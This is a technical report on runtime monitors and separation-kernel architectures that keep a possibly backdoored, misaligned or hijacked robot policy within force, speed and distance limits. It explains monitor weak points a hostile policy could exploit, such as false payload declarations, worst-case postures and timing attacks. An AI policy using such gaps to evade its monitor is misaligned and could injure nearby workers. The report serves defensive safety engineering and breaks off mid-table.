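# Mixed-criticality architectures for bounding what a compromised AI policy can physically do

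## The question, the threat and the basic architecture

A mixed-criticality architecture lets functions whose failures differ in severity share one computer without the less critical ones endangering the more critical. In a car, a music player crash should never delay the brakes, even if both run on the same chip. Burns and Davis (2026), in *Mixed Criticality Systems*, review the research that has followed a 2007 paper by the engineer Steve Vestal. Much of it concerns how to schedule processor time so that critical tasks always meet their deadlines.

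Engineers now apply the same idea to robots and vehicles controlled by a large neural network. The network generates the motion commands, and nobody can prove in advance what they will be. A much smaller program, the monitor, runs alongside the network behind a protective barrier. It checks every command against a safety envelope, which is a set of limits on force, speed, position and distance to people. The open question is whether the monitor can bound what the machine physically does even when the network is adversarial.

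### A robot whose controller nobody can verify

Nomagic, a Warsaw company, makes robots that pick and pack goods in warehouses. *Nomagic AI lab led by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, July 2026) reports that some of them now run a vision-language-action model for Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. Such a model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Nomagic uses it when a robot would otherwise get stuck and call for a person, and says the model has roughly halved those calls. The company concedes that the model alone falls short of 99.9% success. Its older, conventional software acts as a "harness" that catches errors and enforces safety.

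A policy is the learned controller that turns a robot's observations and instructions into motion commands. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most of the recent models of this type have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They compute only a few times a second, so most of those that control arms output a "chunk" of future actions at once, which the robot plays back smoothly. Much larger policies are coming. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one built on a 552-billion-parameter model that still produced a chunk in a median of 216 milliseconds. High benchmark scores are weak evidence of reliability, since some models with near-perfect results fail after small changes to the scene (Kadam and Parsa, 2026).

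Formal verification would give a stronger guarantee than testing because it proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region, not just for the one input tested, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains. The usual technique pushes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes bounds on the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed such bounds for a network with about a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. Depth adds to the difficulty of size, because the bounds that take little compute loosen quickly in deep networks, and the answer is then often "unknown". A method that always reaches a definite answer has to split the problem into cases, whose number can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete for a common type of network, so no known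 method is fast on every instance.

Verification is still limited on larger models. *Veriphi* (2026) tested a 105.8-million-parameter model that plans aircraft logistics and, for 4 of 10 sampled problems, proved it robust to changes of up to 5% in the problem. A typical robot policy is some 30 to 65 times larger. Written instructions add another difficulty. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a verifier that can only query a language model from outside needs a number of queries that grows, in the worst case, with the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten fragments.

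Even a perfect verifier would need a property to verify. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, while the network receives pixels. Nobody has a formula that picks out every image in which a hand is too close to the gripper.

The remaining option is testing, which soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Supporting a failure rate below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent trials without a failure, and the result holds only for conditions like those of the trials. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore do not accept empirical safety as a certificate, and they consider today's vision-language-action models far beyond the reach of existing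 verification tools.

### Four grades of threat

How much protection the monitor needs depends on what might be wrong with the policy. The possibilities fall into four cases of increasing severity.

In the mildest case, the policy encounters an object or lighting condition that was missing from its training data and outputs a bad motion by mistake. Nobody intends the error, so there is no reason to expect it just when the monitor is weakest.

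In the next case, an attacker steers an otherwise sound policy through its inputs, without touching the robot's computer. The attacker might reword an instruction, stick a printed pattern on a box or put up a misleading sign. *SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of 96 papers, lists attacks of all these kinds.

A policy that itself has a bad aim is worse. An attacker may have planted the aim by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model's weights, so that the policy works normally until some trigger appears. Tests without the trigger will not reveal the aim. Or the policy may have learned the aim in ordinary training because the reward measured the wrong thing. Gong and colleagues find little systematic work on this possibility in robots. Either way, the machine may act competently, and over a long time, towards an end its owners would reject.

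In the worst case, the attacker controls all the software in the policy's partition. A partition is a share of the computer's memory, devices and processor time that software in other partitions cannot touch. The policy's partition usually holds far more than the neural network. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) mention Linux, a deep-learning framework such as PyTorch and many third-party libraries, any of which may contain a vulnerability. An attacker who exploits one can ignore the neural network. They can send the monitor any bytes they like, saturate the shared memory, crash and restart their own operating system, or probe the barrier for flaws.

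In this report, "compromised policy" covers a policy under hostile steering or anything worse, as well as one with hidden defects that nobody planted on purpose. In practice, faulty and hostile policies differ in how their bad outputs are distributed. If a monitor mishandles one command in a billion, a faulty policy may never send that command, while a hostile one may search for it and then send only that.

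### One command, from policy to motor

Nesti and colleagues describe a basic architecture that most later designs resemble. One chip carries two partitions, which they call domains. The low-criticality domain runs the neural network under Linux, and they treat it as untrustworthy by definition. The high-criticality domain holds everything on which safety depends: the sensing, the monitor, the link to the motors and a fallback controller. The fallback controller is a simple trusted program that might do nothing more than stop the machine. A separation kernel, which is a minimal operating-system kernel or hypervisor, keeps the domains apart and restricts communication between them to permitted channels. The pattern of an untrusted high-performance controller, a trusted fallback and a monitor that switches between them is called the Simplex architecture, and it predates deep learning.

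Suppose a warehouse arm is reaching into a bin while a worker walks past. The policy uses the camera images and the instruction to compute a chunk of commands for, say, the next half second. It writes them into a block of shared memory, which is its only route towards the motors.

The monitor runs on a much shorter cycle. In each cycle it copies the next command into its own memory, so that nothing in the policy's partition can change the command after the check. It then reads the joint encoders, which measure the arm's position and speed, and a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the worker. Both devices belong to the monitor's partition, and the monitor does not use the policy's own estimate of the scene.

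Suppose the command would move the gripper at 1.5 metres per second, and the limit with a person that close is 0.25. The monitor can scale the command down to the limit, acting as a safety filter, or reject it and let the fallback controller brake. It also has to look ahead, because a command can respect every limit now and still leave too little room to stop. The command that results from the check goes to the motor drives, which accept commands only from the monitor's partition. If the policy sends no command in time, or sends a malformed one, the monitor treats that as a rejected command.

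Many designers have put the two halves on separate computers. Nesti and colleagues object that this duplicates hardware in machines that are short of space, weight and power. The objection is fair, but on a shared chip the policy and the monitor compete for caches, memory and buses, so the design has to isolate them in time as well as in space.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, deservedly or not. In this architecture, the trusted computing base includes the monitor, the fallback controller, the sensors and their drivers, the separation kernel, the processor and the boot code. The policy, Linux and the deep-learning framework are outside it. For programs and specifications written by a model, Zheng and colleagues state that the model can remain outside the trusted computing base as long as small,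 trustworthy checkers validate whatever the system accepts. For a running machine, they describe the same division as one between capability and authority. The policy provides the capability, but it has authority over the motors only while the monitor's conditions hold.

### The claim, and what it rests on

The claim under test is that the machine stays within the safety envelope for every possible sequence of policy outputs, provided that six conditions hold.

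1. The limits are right. A machine that respects them does not injure people in the ways they are meant to prevent.
2. The monitor's logic is right. It never accepts a command that would put the machine beyond the fallback controller's power to save it.
3. The monitor senses truly and has the last word on the motors. A blocked scanner breaks this condition, and so does a forgotten maintenance port that leads straight to the drives.
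4. The policy cannot alter the monitor, which includes its code, its data and the stored limits.
5. The policy cannot delay the monitor. An arm moving at 1.5 metres per second covers another 15 centimetres if the braking command comes a tenth of a second late.
6. The hardware, the boot process and the configuration are as assumed. One wrong line in a configuration file can hand the motor drives to the policy's partition, and a flawless kernel will then faithfully enforce the mistake.

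The guarantee fails if any of the six conditions fails, and the grade of threat determines which are at risk. A policy that makes mistakes, or that has a bad aim but runs on intact software, mainly sends bad commands, which test the limits, the logic and the sensing. It can also disrupt the timing without any attack, because neural networks on graphics processors run with highly variable delays and contend for shared resources, as Nesti and colleagues observe. An attacker who controls the whole partition can attack all six conditions.

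A guarantee of this form needs no trust in the policy, as a short induction shows. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe from there; all such states lie within the envelope. Suppose that from any recoverable state, whatever command arrives, the command the monitor lets through leaves the machine in a recoverable state one step later. A machine that starts in a recoverable state is then still in one after the first step, and by the same reasoning after every later step. The proof covers all sequences of commands, so it holds whether they come from a good policy, a random number generator or an attacker who has read the monitor's source code.

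The proof is also far smaller than one about the policy would be. A command to an arm is a few numbers, about one per joint, and the monitor's acceptance test depends only on those numbers and its own sensor readings, so the proof does not have to cover images or language. The proof does not establish whether anyone can build a monitor with the required property for a real arm, with friction, payloads and sensor noise, and much of the engineering goes into that problem.

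This claim depends on the word "every", which is easy to weaken by accident. Corsi and colleagues use a closely related design, in which a large model passes a short list of bounded numbers to a very small network with two layers of 32 units each. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors and picks the final action. They verify it for all values of those numbers, so that hallucinations in the large model should not matter, and add a runtime check for the regions they could not certify. In their experiments the protected robots committed no safety violations. But their verifier certifies regions statistically, so a certified region may contain a small share of unsafe points. Their bound on the rate of violations multiplies that share by the highest concentration of the robot's visits to any part of the input space. This is reasonable for a policy that is trying to do its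 job. A hostile policy, however, can hold its output at a single unsafe point for as long as the sensor readings allow, which makes the concentration grow without limit, and the bound then no longer rules out any rate of violations.

The claim is also narrow in that it covers only the policy's commands and doesn't involve fixing the policy itself. Gong and colleagues note that a monitor may block a poisoned model's unsafe motions, but the model is still poisoned when the next task begins. In Nesti and colleagues' design, the monitor returns control to the policy once its checks indicate that this is safe. A compromised policy can then issue unsafe commands again, perhaps thousands of times a day, and the guarantee has to hold each time.

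## How limits on force, speed and distance are set

People can still get hurt if a monitor perfectly enforces the wrong limits. Designers of industrial robots take most of these limits from ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpieces and the surrounding cell.

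The standard offers two main ways to let people work near a moving robot. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away that it can stop before touching anyone. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too light to cause pain.

### What changed in 2025

ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025 to replace those of 2011. Until then, the numerical limits for shared workspaces were in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. Part 2 now incorporates that specification, which ISO (2025) lists among the main changes, along with clearer rules for safety functions and new cybersecurity requirements. The new editions drop the term "collaborative robot" because ISO now holds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that might be harmless with a foam gripper could be dangerous with a blade.

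Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) report in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that ISO moved the contact limits unchanged into Annex M of Part 2. This is a little surprising, since ISO had written in the 2016 specification that it expected the force values to evolve. Annex M is informative, meaning it is guidance, whereas Annex L, on the separation distance, is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply it.

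Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. *The new standards for industrial robots* (IBF Solutions, September 2026) describes Class I robots as very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment. It also reports that both parts are now harmonised standards in the European Union. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the new edition specifies a test for the maximum force of a Class I robot. Weak motors are useful against a hostile policy because no command can make them exceed their maximum force. Most industrial robots are stronger and fall into Class II, so their limits depend on a monitor.

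### Keeping a distance

The protective distance is the smallest gap from which the robot can still stop before it reaches an approaching person. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* writes it as a sum of six terms:

S = S_H + S_R + S_S + C + Z_R + Z_D

S_H is how far the person travels before the robot has stopped. S_R is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, and S_S is how far it travels while braking. C is an intrusion allowance for a hand or arm that reaches ahead of the point where the sensor detects the person. Z_R and Z_D are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the robot and the person.

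Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then stops in 0.3 seconds at constant braking. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres before the brakes act and another 0.15 metres while braking, because its average speed during the stop is half its initial speed. Adding a combined 0.2 metres for the allowance and the uncertainties gives a protective distance of 1.09 metres.

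More than half of that distance is the person's own movement. Slowing the robot still helps, partly because a slower robot stops sooner and gives the person less time to approach. With the same braking, a robot at 0.5 m/s needs only about 0.69 metres. A monitor can therefore measure the distance and use the formula to calculate the highest speed it can allow. A hostile policy may run at that speed whenever a person is near, so the formula has to be accurate at that limit.

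The human speed is an assumption. The usual figure of 1.6 m/s is a walking speed from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safety sensors. The standard's approach speeds do not account for running, jumping or falling (ISO, 2010). Someone running at 4 m/s covers 1.6 metres in the 0.4 seconds the example robot needs to stop, which is more than the whole protective distance.

Strictly, the monitor should compute the distance for every pair of moving parts, counting the tool and the load as parts of the robot. If its model of the robot ends at the gripper and the policy makes the robot pick up a one-metre rod, the tip of the rod can touch a person while the computed distance is still one metre.

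### How fast a robot may touch someone

Under power and force limiting, each body region has a maximum force and pressure. A monitor has to limit the robot's speed before contact, because the force of an impact peaks within hundredths of a second or less, which is too soon to measure it and then react.

Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a simple model. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses together then have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start, and the difference is ½μv², where

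μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is the reduced mass of the pair. The missing energy is in the spring. A spring under force F stores F²/2k, and setting the two energies equal gives the greatest permissible contact speed:

v = F / √(μk)

Whether the robot and the body part then bounce apart makes no difference, because the force has already peaked. The 2016 specification's derivation of the same formula assumes a collision with no bounce, but Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary.

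The robot's effective mass is the part of its mass that a person feels in the collision. The standard's simple rule adds the payload to half the mass of all moving parts, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. The 2016 specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the hand 0.6 kg and 75 newtons per millimetre. Both regions have a limit of 280 newtons in a brief impact. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives that limit for the back of the hand during the first half-second, after which it drops to 140 newtons.

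For the chest, μ is 10.9 kg and the speed limit is 0.54 m/s. For the hand, μ is 0.58 kg and the limit is 1.35 m/s. The robot can hit the hand at a much higher speed with the same force because the hand is light and the impact pushes it away.

This advantage disappears if the hand is against a table. ISO calls contact "quasi-static" when the robot can clamp a body part against something, and "transient" when the part can recoil. A clamped hand behaves as if its mass were infinite, so μ becomes the full 15 kg. Together with the lower force limit of 140 newtons, this reduces the permissible speed to 0.13 m/s, a tenth of the value for a free hand.

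The 2016 specification lowers the permitted force for clamping but still uses the masses of body parts that can recoil, which would allow 0.67 m/s against the clamped hand. Zanella and colleagues conclude that this may underestimate the risk, and by their model, the hand's limit is five times as high as it should be. The table shows the results for a robot with an effective mass of 15 kg, and its last row uses newer force values from volunteers.

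| Contact | Chest | Back of hand |
|---|---|---|
| Free to recoil, 280 N | 0.54 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Clamped, 140 N, masses as in the 2016 specification | 0.27 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Clamped, 140 N, no recoil | 0.23 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Free to recoil, limits of Behrens and colleagues (110 N and 250 N) | 0.21 m/s | 1.20 m/s |

A common fixed speed limit is 250 mm/s, which IBF Solutions lists as the maximum for the mandatory "reduced speed" safety function. That is slow enough for people to get out of the way in most situations, but it is nearly twice the clamped limit for the hand in this example.

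The model assumes that momentum is conserved during the collision, so it leaves out any push from the motors. A hostile policy can command full torque towards the person at the moment of contact. Adding a steady 100 newtons from the motors to the model raises the peak force on the chest from 280 newtons to about 360, even if the robot arrives at exactly the permitted speed. If a body part is clamped, the motors also keep pushing on it after the impact. The monitor therefore has to limit motor torque as well as speed.

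### Where the force values come from

The 2016 specification does not allow accidental contact to go beyond the onset of pain. Its pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small probe slowly against 29 body sites on 100 healthy adults until each person reported pain. The calculation above uses the force limits, which have a weaker basis. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes them as preliminary estimates from a survey of the literature. The specification doubles these limits for brief impacts, except at the head and face. Zanella and colleagues cite two studies, from 1995 and 2003, to support the doubling.

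Behrens and colleagues set out to replace these estimates with measurements. They recruited 112 volunteers of working age and tested 28 places on the body. For impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg at the volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported slight pain. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pressed a probe into the skin, and the volunteer held a switch that could release the probe.

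The proposed limit for impacts with a blunt, padded surface is 110 newtons at the chest, well under half the present 280. The corresponding speed for the 15 kg robot is 0.21 m/s. The proposed limit at the back of the hand is 250 newtons, close to the present value. Setting impact limits at twice the clamping limits was roughly right on average for blunt contact, where the mean ratio was 1.8, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body.

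Behrens and colleagues set these limits at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds for a workforce that is 70% male, so about three quarters of such a group would feel pain before the force reached the limit. They chose that percentile because the specification's pressure limits use it.

The argument for accepting limits above the pain threshold is that pain comes well before injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at around three times the pain threshold, and they worry that pain limits make robots needlessly slow. None of their own volunteers was injured. But the present chest limit is already about 2.5 times the one they propose, so if both findings are right, it leaves little margin before injury. The evidence on injury is also thin, with only one pilot study on several subjects when they wrote.

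The Mainz pressure values also have problems. Behrens and colleagues repeated the procedure on a control group of 11 people with the same kind of probe, and the Mainz values were on average 2.8 times theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz researchers reported a pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre but a force of only 36 newtons. These figures are hard to reconcile, because that pressure over just one square centimetre requires 335 newtons. The control group was small, but Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body, and Behrens and colleagues found those results much closer to their own. The discrepancy looks more like a measurement problem in the Mainz data than a difference between groups of people.

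Other experiments have not settled the values. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, pressed on 29 parts of the body in 40 healthy men and measured both the onset of pain and the most pain each man could bear. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports an impact trial on 37 subjects, with two contact surfaces and two places on the body. Its results differed considerably from those of earlier studies because each study had used different contact conditions, and the paper calls for a method of combining the results.

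The limits come from tests on a fairly narrow group of people. Park and colleagues and Han and colleagues tested only men. Behrens and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical condition that might cause complications. Their physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle as too dangerous, so the team set the neck's limits by multiplying the temple's by 1.2. The masses used for body parts also may not represent everyone who works beside a robot, since the sources ISO cites in the 2016 specification include a 1988 report on the body measurements of male military aviators.

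### What breaks the numbers

A force that is harmless from a padded arm can pierce skin through a screwdriver, because pressure is force divided by contact area. Zanella and colleagues point out that when pressure is the binding limit, the permissible speed is proportional to the contact area. A tip with a tenth of the assumed area cuts the permissible speed to a tenth, and a needle or blade would have to move too slowly to be useful. A larger area permits a proportionally higher speed, but only until the contact reaches the separate limit on total force.

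The formulas have no term for a load's temperature or chemistry. ISO notes that a small payload, such as a hot metal bolt, can be harmful, while a large one, such as a box of paper tissues, can be harmless. Part 2 does not cover the hazards of loads like molten metal or acid.

Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for contact between a person's face and a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kg when it carries no tool. The limit is 0.15 m/s if the head can recoil and 0.10 m/s if it is clamped. In the clamped case, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the robot's effective mass, so it would be about 0.06 m/s for an effective mass of 15 kg. The same calculation can't be done for the eyes, because they are not among the 29 places on the body that were tested.

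Part 2 applies to workplaces where only working adults are allowed near the robot, so its limits don't cover children. It also excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and hazards from the movement of a mobile base that carries an arm. Scaling the adult values down for a child would be unsafe. A child's lighter body recoils more easily, so putting a smaller mass into the formula would raise the permitted speed, while the force that a child's tissue tolerates is unknown. A child's face may also be at the height where the designer expected an adult's chest. Robots are moving towards homes faster than the standards are being adapted. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that research on humanoid robots lags in adapting the main safety standards.

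If the example arm carries 15 kg instead of the declared 5, its effective mass is 25 kg instead of 15. At the speed limit set for the lower effective mass, the peak force rises from 280 to about 330 newtons on a free chest, and from 140 to about 180 on a clamped body part. The force on a free hand barely changes, because the hand is so much lighter than the arm. A heavier robot also takes longer to stop, which increases the protective distance. If the stop takes 0.45 seconds instead of 0.3, that distance grows from 1.09 to about 1.4 metres.

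### Which inputs a hostile policy can choose

A hostile policy that controls the robot's motion can choose many of the inputs used to set these limits, because they depend on what the robot does, but it cannot change the stiffness of a person's chest or the speed at which people walk.

A compromised policy can choose which part of a person's body to approach, at what height, and whether a wall or table stands behind it. It can also choose the robot arm's posture, which changes the arm's effective mass. This mass can be calculated more exactly than the half-mass rule allows by using the arm's joint angles and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues note that the half-mass rule is usually cautious but underestimates the mass in some postures and therefore allows too high a speed. A hostile policy can seek out those postures, so the monitor should use either the exact value for the current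 posture or the largest value the arm can reach.

Payload and tool data are a bigger problem because they often reach the monitor through software. When a gripper picks something up, the task program commonly sends the new payload value to the robot's controller. If that value comes from the policy's partition, a hostile policy can report an empty gripper while the arm is carrying its maximum load. Part 2 of the ISO standard has separate clauses on payload settings, tool settings and the configuration of safety functions.

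The simplest defence is to ignore the declaration and always assume the heaviest load the robot can lift, but this makes the robot slower than necessary most of the time. The monitor can instead estimate the weight from torque sensors that belong to its own partition, holding the arm at the slow limit until it has an estimate. For tools, it can read an identity signal from the tool changer over its own wiring. A designer can also keep sharp tools out of the robot's reach. None of these measures helps if the policy picks a knife out of a bin of stock, because the monitor cannot identify what the gripper is holding.

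The same problem limits a popular way of making robots faster. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* reports that operators typically set one constant speed for the worst collision possible at a workplace. Zanella and colleagues calculate that a robot could move more than ten times faster if it were known that the likely contact was with an arm or torso, and that nothing behind the person could clamp that body part. But this information would become an input to the safety envelope, so it would have to come from outside the policy's partition, through sensors and software good enough to join the trusted computing base. A fixed worst-case speed needs none of this information, but at 0.06 m/s the 15 kg arm would take ten seconds to move 60 centimetres.

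Some proposals described in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) compromise by switching between the two modes according to distance. They use separation monitoring while people are far away and contact limits once they come close, so the robot can work at full speed in an empty cell. The monitor needs a trustworthy measurement of the distance to the nearest person, and it has to start slowing the arm early enough to reach the contact speed by the time the person could first touch it. It also has to allow for the length of anything the gripper might be holding.

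## How a monitor keeps any controller within the limits

A machine can be within every limit on force, speed and distance and still be unable to avoid breaking one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor therefore has to check whether the machine could still avoid a violation after carrying out each command.

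### The Simplex switch

In the Simplex architecture, this means checking that the machine stays within the recoverable set, the set of all recoverable states. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor repeats four steps in every cycle:

1. It reads the machine's state from its sensors.
2. It uses a model of the machine to predict the state one cycle later if the policy's command goes through.
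3. If the predicted state is recoverable, it passes the command on.
4. If not, it sends the fallback controller's command instead.

If a monitor tested only the current state, a robot just inside the boundary would pass the test, and the policy's command could then carry it across. The next test would fail, but one cycle too late for the fallback controller to help.

The safety claim rests on an induction that doesn't depend on how the policy works. Every cycle must end in a recoverable state, whatever command the policy sends. The monitor passes a command only if it predicts that the next state will be recoverable. If it rejects the command, the fallback controller takes over from a state that is already recoverable and, by definition, keeps the system within the recoverable set.

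The prediction in step 2 assumes that one known command stays in force until the next check. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a stricter test, which assumes the untrusted controller could do anything during that time. Every state the machine could reach before the next check must be safe, and every state it could be in at the next check must be recoverable. For example, the paper's simulated rover turns back to its charger while its battery still has enough charge to run both wheels at full speed until the next check and then make the whole return trip.

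### Braking before a fixed obstacle

Suppose a mobile robot drives straight towards a fixed obstacle at distance d. Its brakes give a constant deceleration a, and a delay τ passes between the monitor's measurement and the moment the brakes act. At speed v, the robot covers vτ during the delay and v²/2a while braking, so it stops in time if

vτ + v²/2a ≤ d

Solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

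v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

With a = 2 m/s², τ = 0.1 s and d = 1 m, the speed limit is about 1.81 m/s. The robot travels 0.18 m during the delay and 0.82 m while braking. The corresponding example in Hobbs and colleagues has no delay, which would raise the limit here to 2 m/s. At that speed, a robot with a 0.1 s delay would need 1.2 m to stop.

The formula also assumes that the robot holds its speed during the delay, but a hostile policy could make it accelerate. If a robot moving at 1.81 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for that tenth of a second, it reaches 2.01 m/s and again needs about 1.2 metres to stop. Allowing for the acceleration lowers the permitted speed to 1.62 m/s. The monitor should therefore assume the greatest acceleration the motors can produce, unless the commands it has already accepted rule that out.

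### Handing control back

Once the fallback controller takes over, the monitor needs a rule for returning control to the policy. The simplest rule is to return it as soon as a command from the policy passes the check. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can cause chatter, in which control flips back and forth every few cycles and wears out the actuators. Hysteresis prevents most chatter by making the condition for return stricter than the condition for takeover. In the braking example, the fallback controller might take over at the speed limit and keep control until the robot has slowed to 80% of that limit.

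A latched design keeps the fallback controller in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a person inspecting and resetting the machine. The safety proof does not depend on either measure, because every command must still pass the check after control returns. But without them, a compromised policy can repeatedly accelerate to the limit and force the brakes on. A sensible precaution is to count the rejected commands and latch after a certain number.

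### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, often with hard braking. A safety filter instead searches for the permitted command closest to the one the policy sent. It usually does this with a control barrier function, a smooth function h of the machine's state x that is positive inside the set of safe states, zero on its boundary and negative outside it.

For a machine whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the command u, the filter requires

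∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under that command. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h can fall quickly when the machine is far from the boundary, but it must fall more slowly as the machine gets closer and cannot fall at all on the boundary. A machine that starts inside the safe set therefore stays there.

In each cycle, the filter finds the command u that minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², the squared difference from the policy's command, among those that meet the condition and lie within the motors' range. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. The condition is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, and standard software solves one this small in milliseconds.

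Suppose a robot sets its speed v directly and must stay at least 0.2 metres from an obstacle at distance d. With h = d − 0.2 and α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.2). At 0.7 metres, the filter reduces a command of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s, and at 0.3 metres it allows only 0.2 m/s.

This simple choice of h fails on a robot that cannot change its speed instantly. At 2.2 metres from the obstacle, the rule permits 4 m/s, but a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs four metres to stop from that speed. As the robot gets closer, the filter requires more deceleration than the brakes can deliver, and the optimisation has no solution. The designer can avoid this by including the braking distance in h. With h = 2a(d − 0.2) − v² and no delay, h is at least zero exactly when an approaching robot can still stop in time.

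The optimisation can also fail when two conditions conflict, for instance if people approach an arm from opposite sides. It can fail, too, at arm postures where no available joint motion changes h. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require a proof that every state in the safe set has at least one permitted command. Without that proof, the filter needs a fallback for the cycles in which it finds no solution. The fallback is usually to stop, but stopping takes time, so the filter still depends on a recoverable set, and the designer has to show that the machine can stop safely from any state where the optimisation fails.

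### Computing what is recoverable

A formula can describe the recoverable set for a single robot and a wall, but rarely for a machine with many joints. Reachability analysis computes every state a machine could reach from a given set of states, accounting for disturbances and measurement errors.

One approach computes the recoverable set in advance. One way is to solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid of states, which yields the largest possible set, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A six-joint arm has twelve variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with 100 values per variable would need 10^24 points. Faster methods look for a smaller set that is easier to describe, but the robot then can't use some states that are in fact recoverable.

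The monitor can instead simulate the recovery while the machine runs. It starts from the predicted next state, applies the fallback controller and checks that the machine stays within its limits until it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. This needs no map of the whole recoverable set and adapts easily to new surroundings. Hobbs and colleagues point out that prediction errors accumulate over a longer recovery, and that a simulation that checks only separate moments can miss a violation between them.

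*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a design that analyses each fallback controller in advance, then assembles a recoverable region for the current situation at runtime. Assembling the region took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the slowest case, both well within the 50-millisecond control period. But a hostile policy could look for states that make the calculation slow, so the monitor's time budget has to cover the slowest case.

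### Black-Box Simplex

Classical Simplex needs a fallback controller that has been proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement by having the monitor always hold a complete plan for reaching safety that it has already checked. In each cycle, the policy proposes one command, and an unverified fallback controller adds the commands meant to bring the machine to safety afterwards. The monitor simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence keeps the machine safe forever, for example by ending with it at rest, it becomes the new plan. Otherwise, the monitor discards it and continues with the old one.

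The proof requires only that the first plan is safe and that the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. Both controllers can be wrong or even hostile. They can also be slow, because the monitor keeps to its stored plan if the calculation takes too long. Mehmood and colleagues note that safety alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that rejects every proposal also satisfies the theorem. The amount of useful work the system does still depends on how good the controllers are.

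Mehmood and colleagues tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle, with neural networks as the fallback controller. With three aircraft and only the networks in control, two aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the smallest gap was 1,500.5 feet. A margin of half a foot is only possible because the monitor's model of the aircraft matched the simulation. In a real system, the monitor would have to check every state that disturbances could produce. This took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop for seven simple robots, but Mehmood and colleagues describe the same calculation as intractable for large nonlinear systems.

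A stored plan that was safe half a second ago may now lead through a person who has moved, so the original check has to allow for everywhere people could have moved in the meantime.

| Method | What the designer must supply | Work in each cycle | Where performance is lost |
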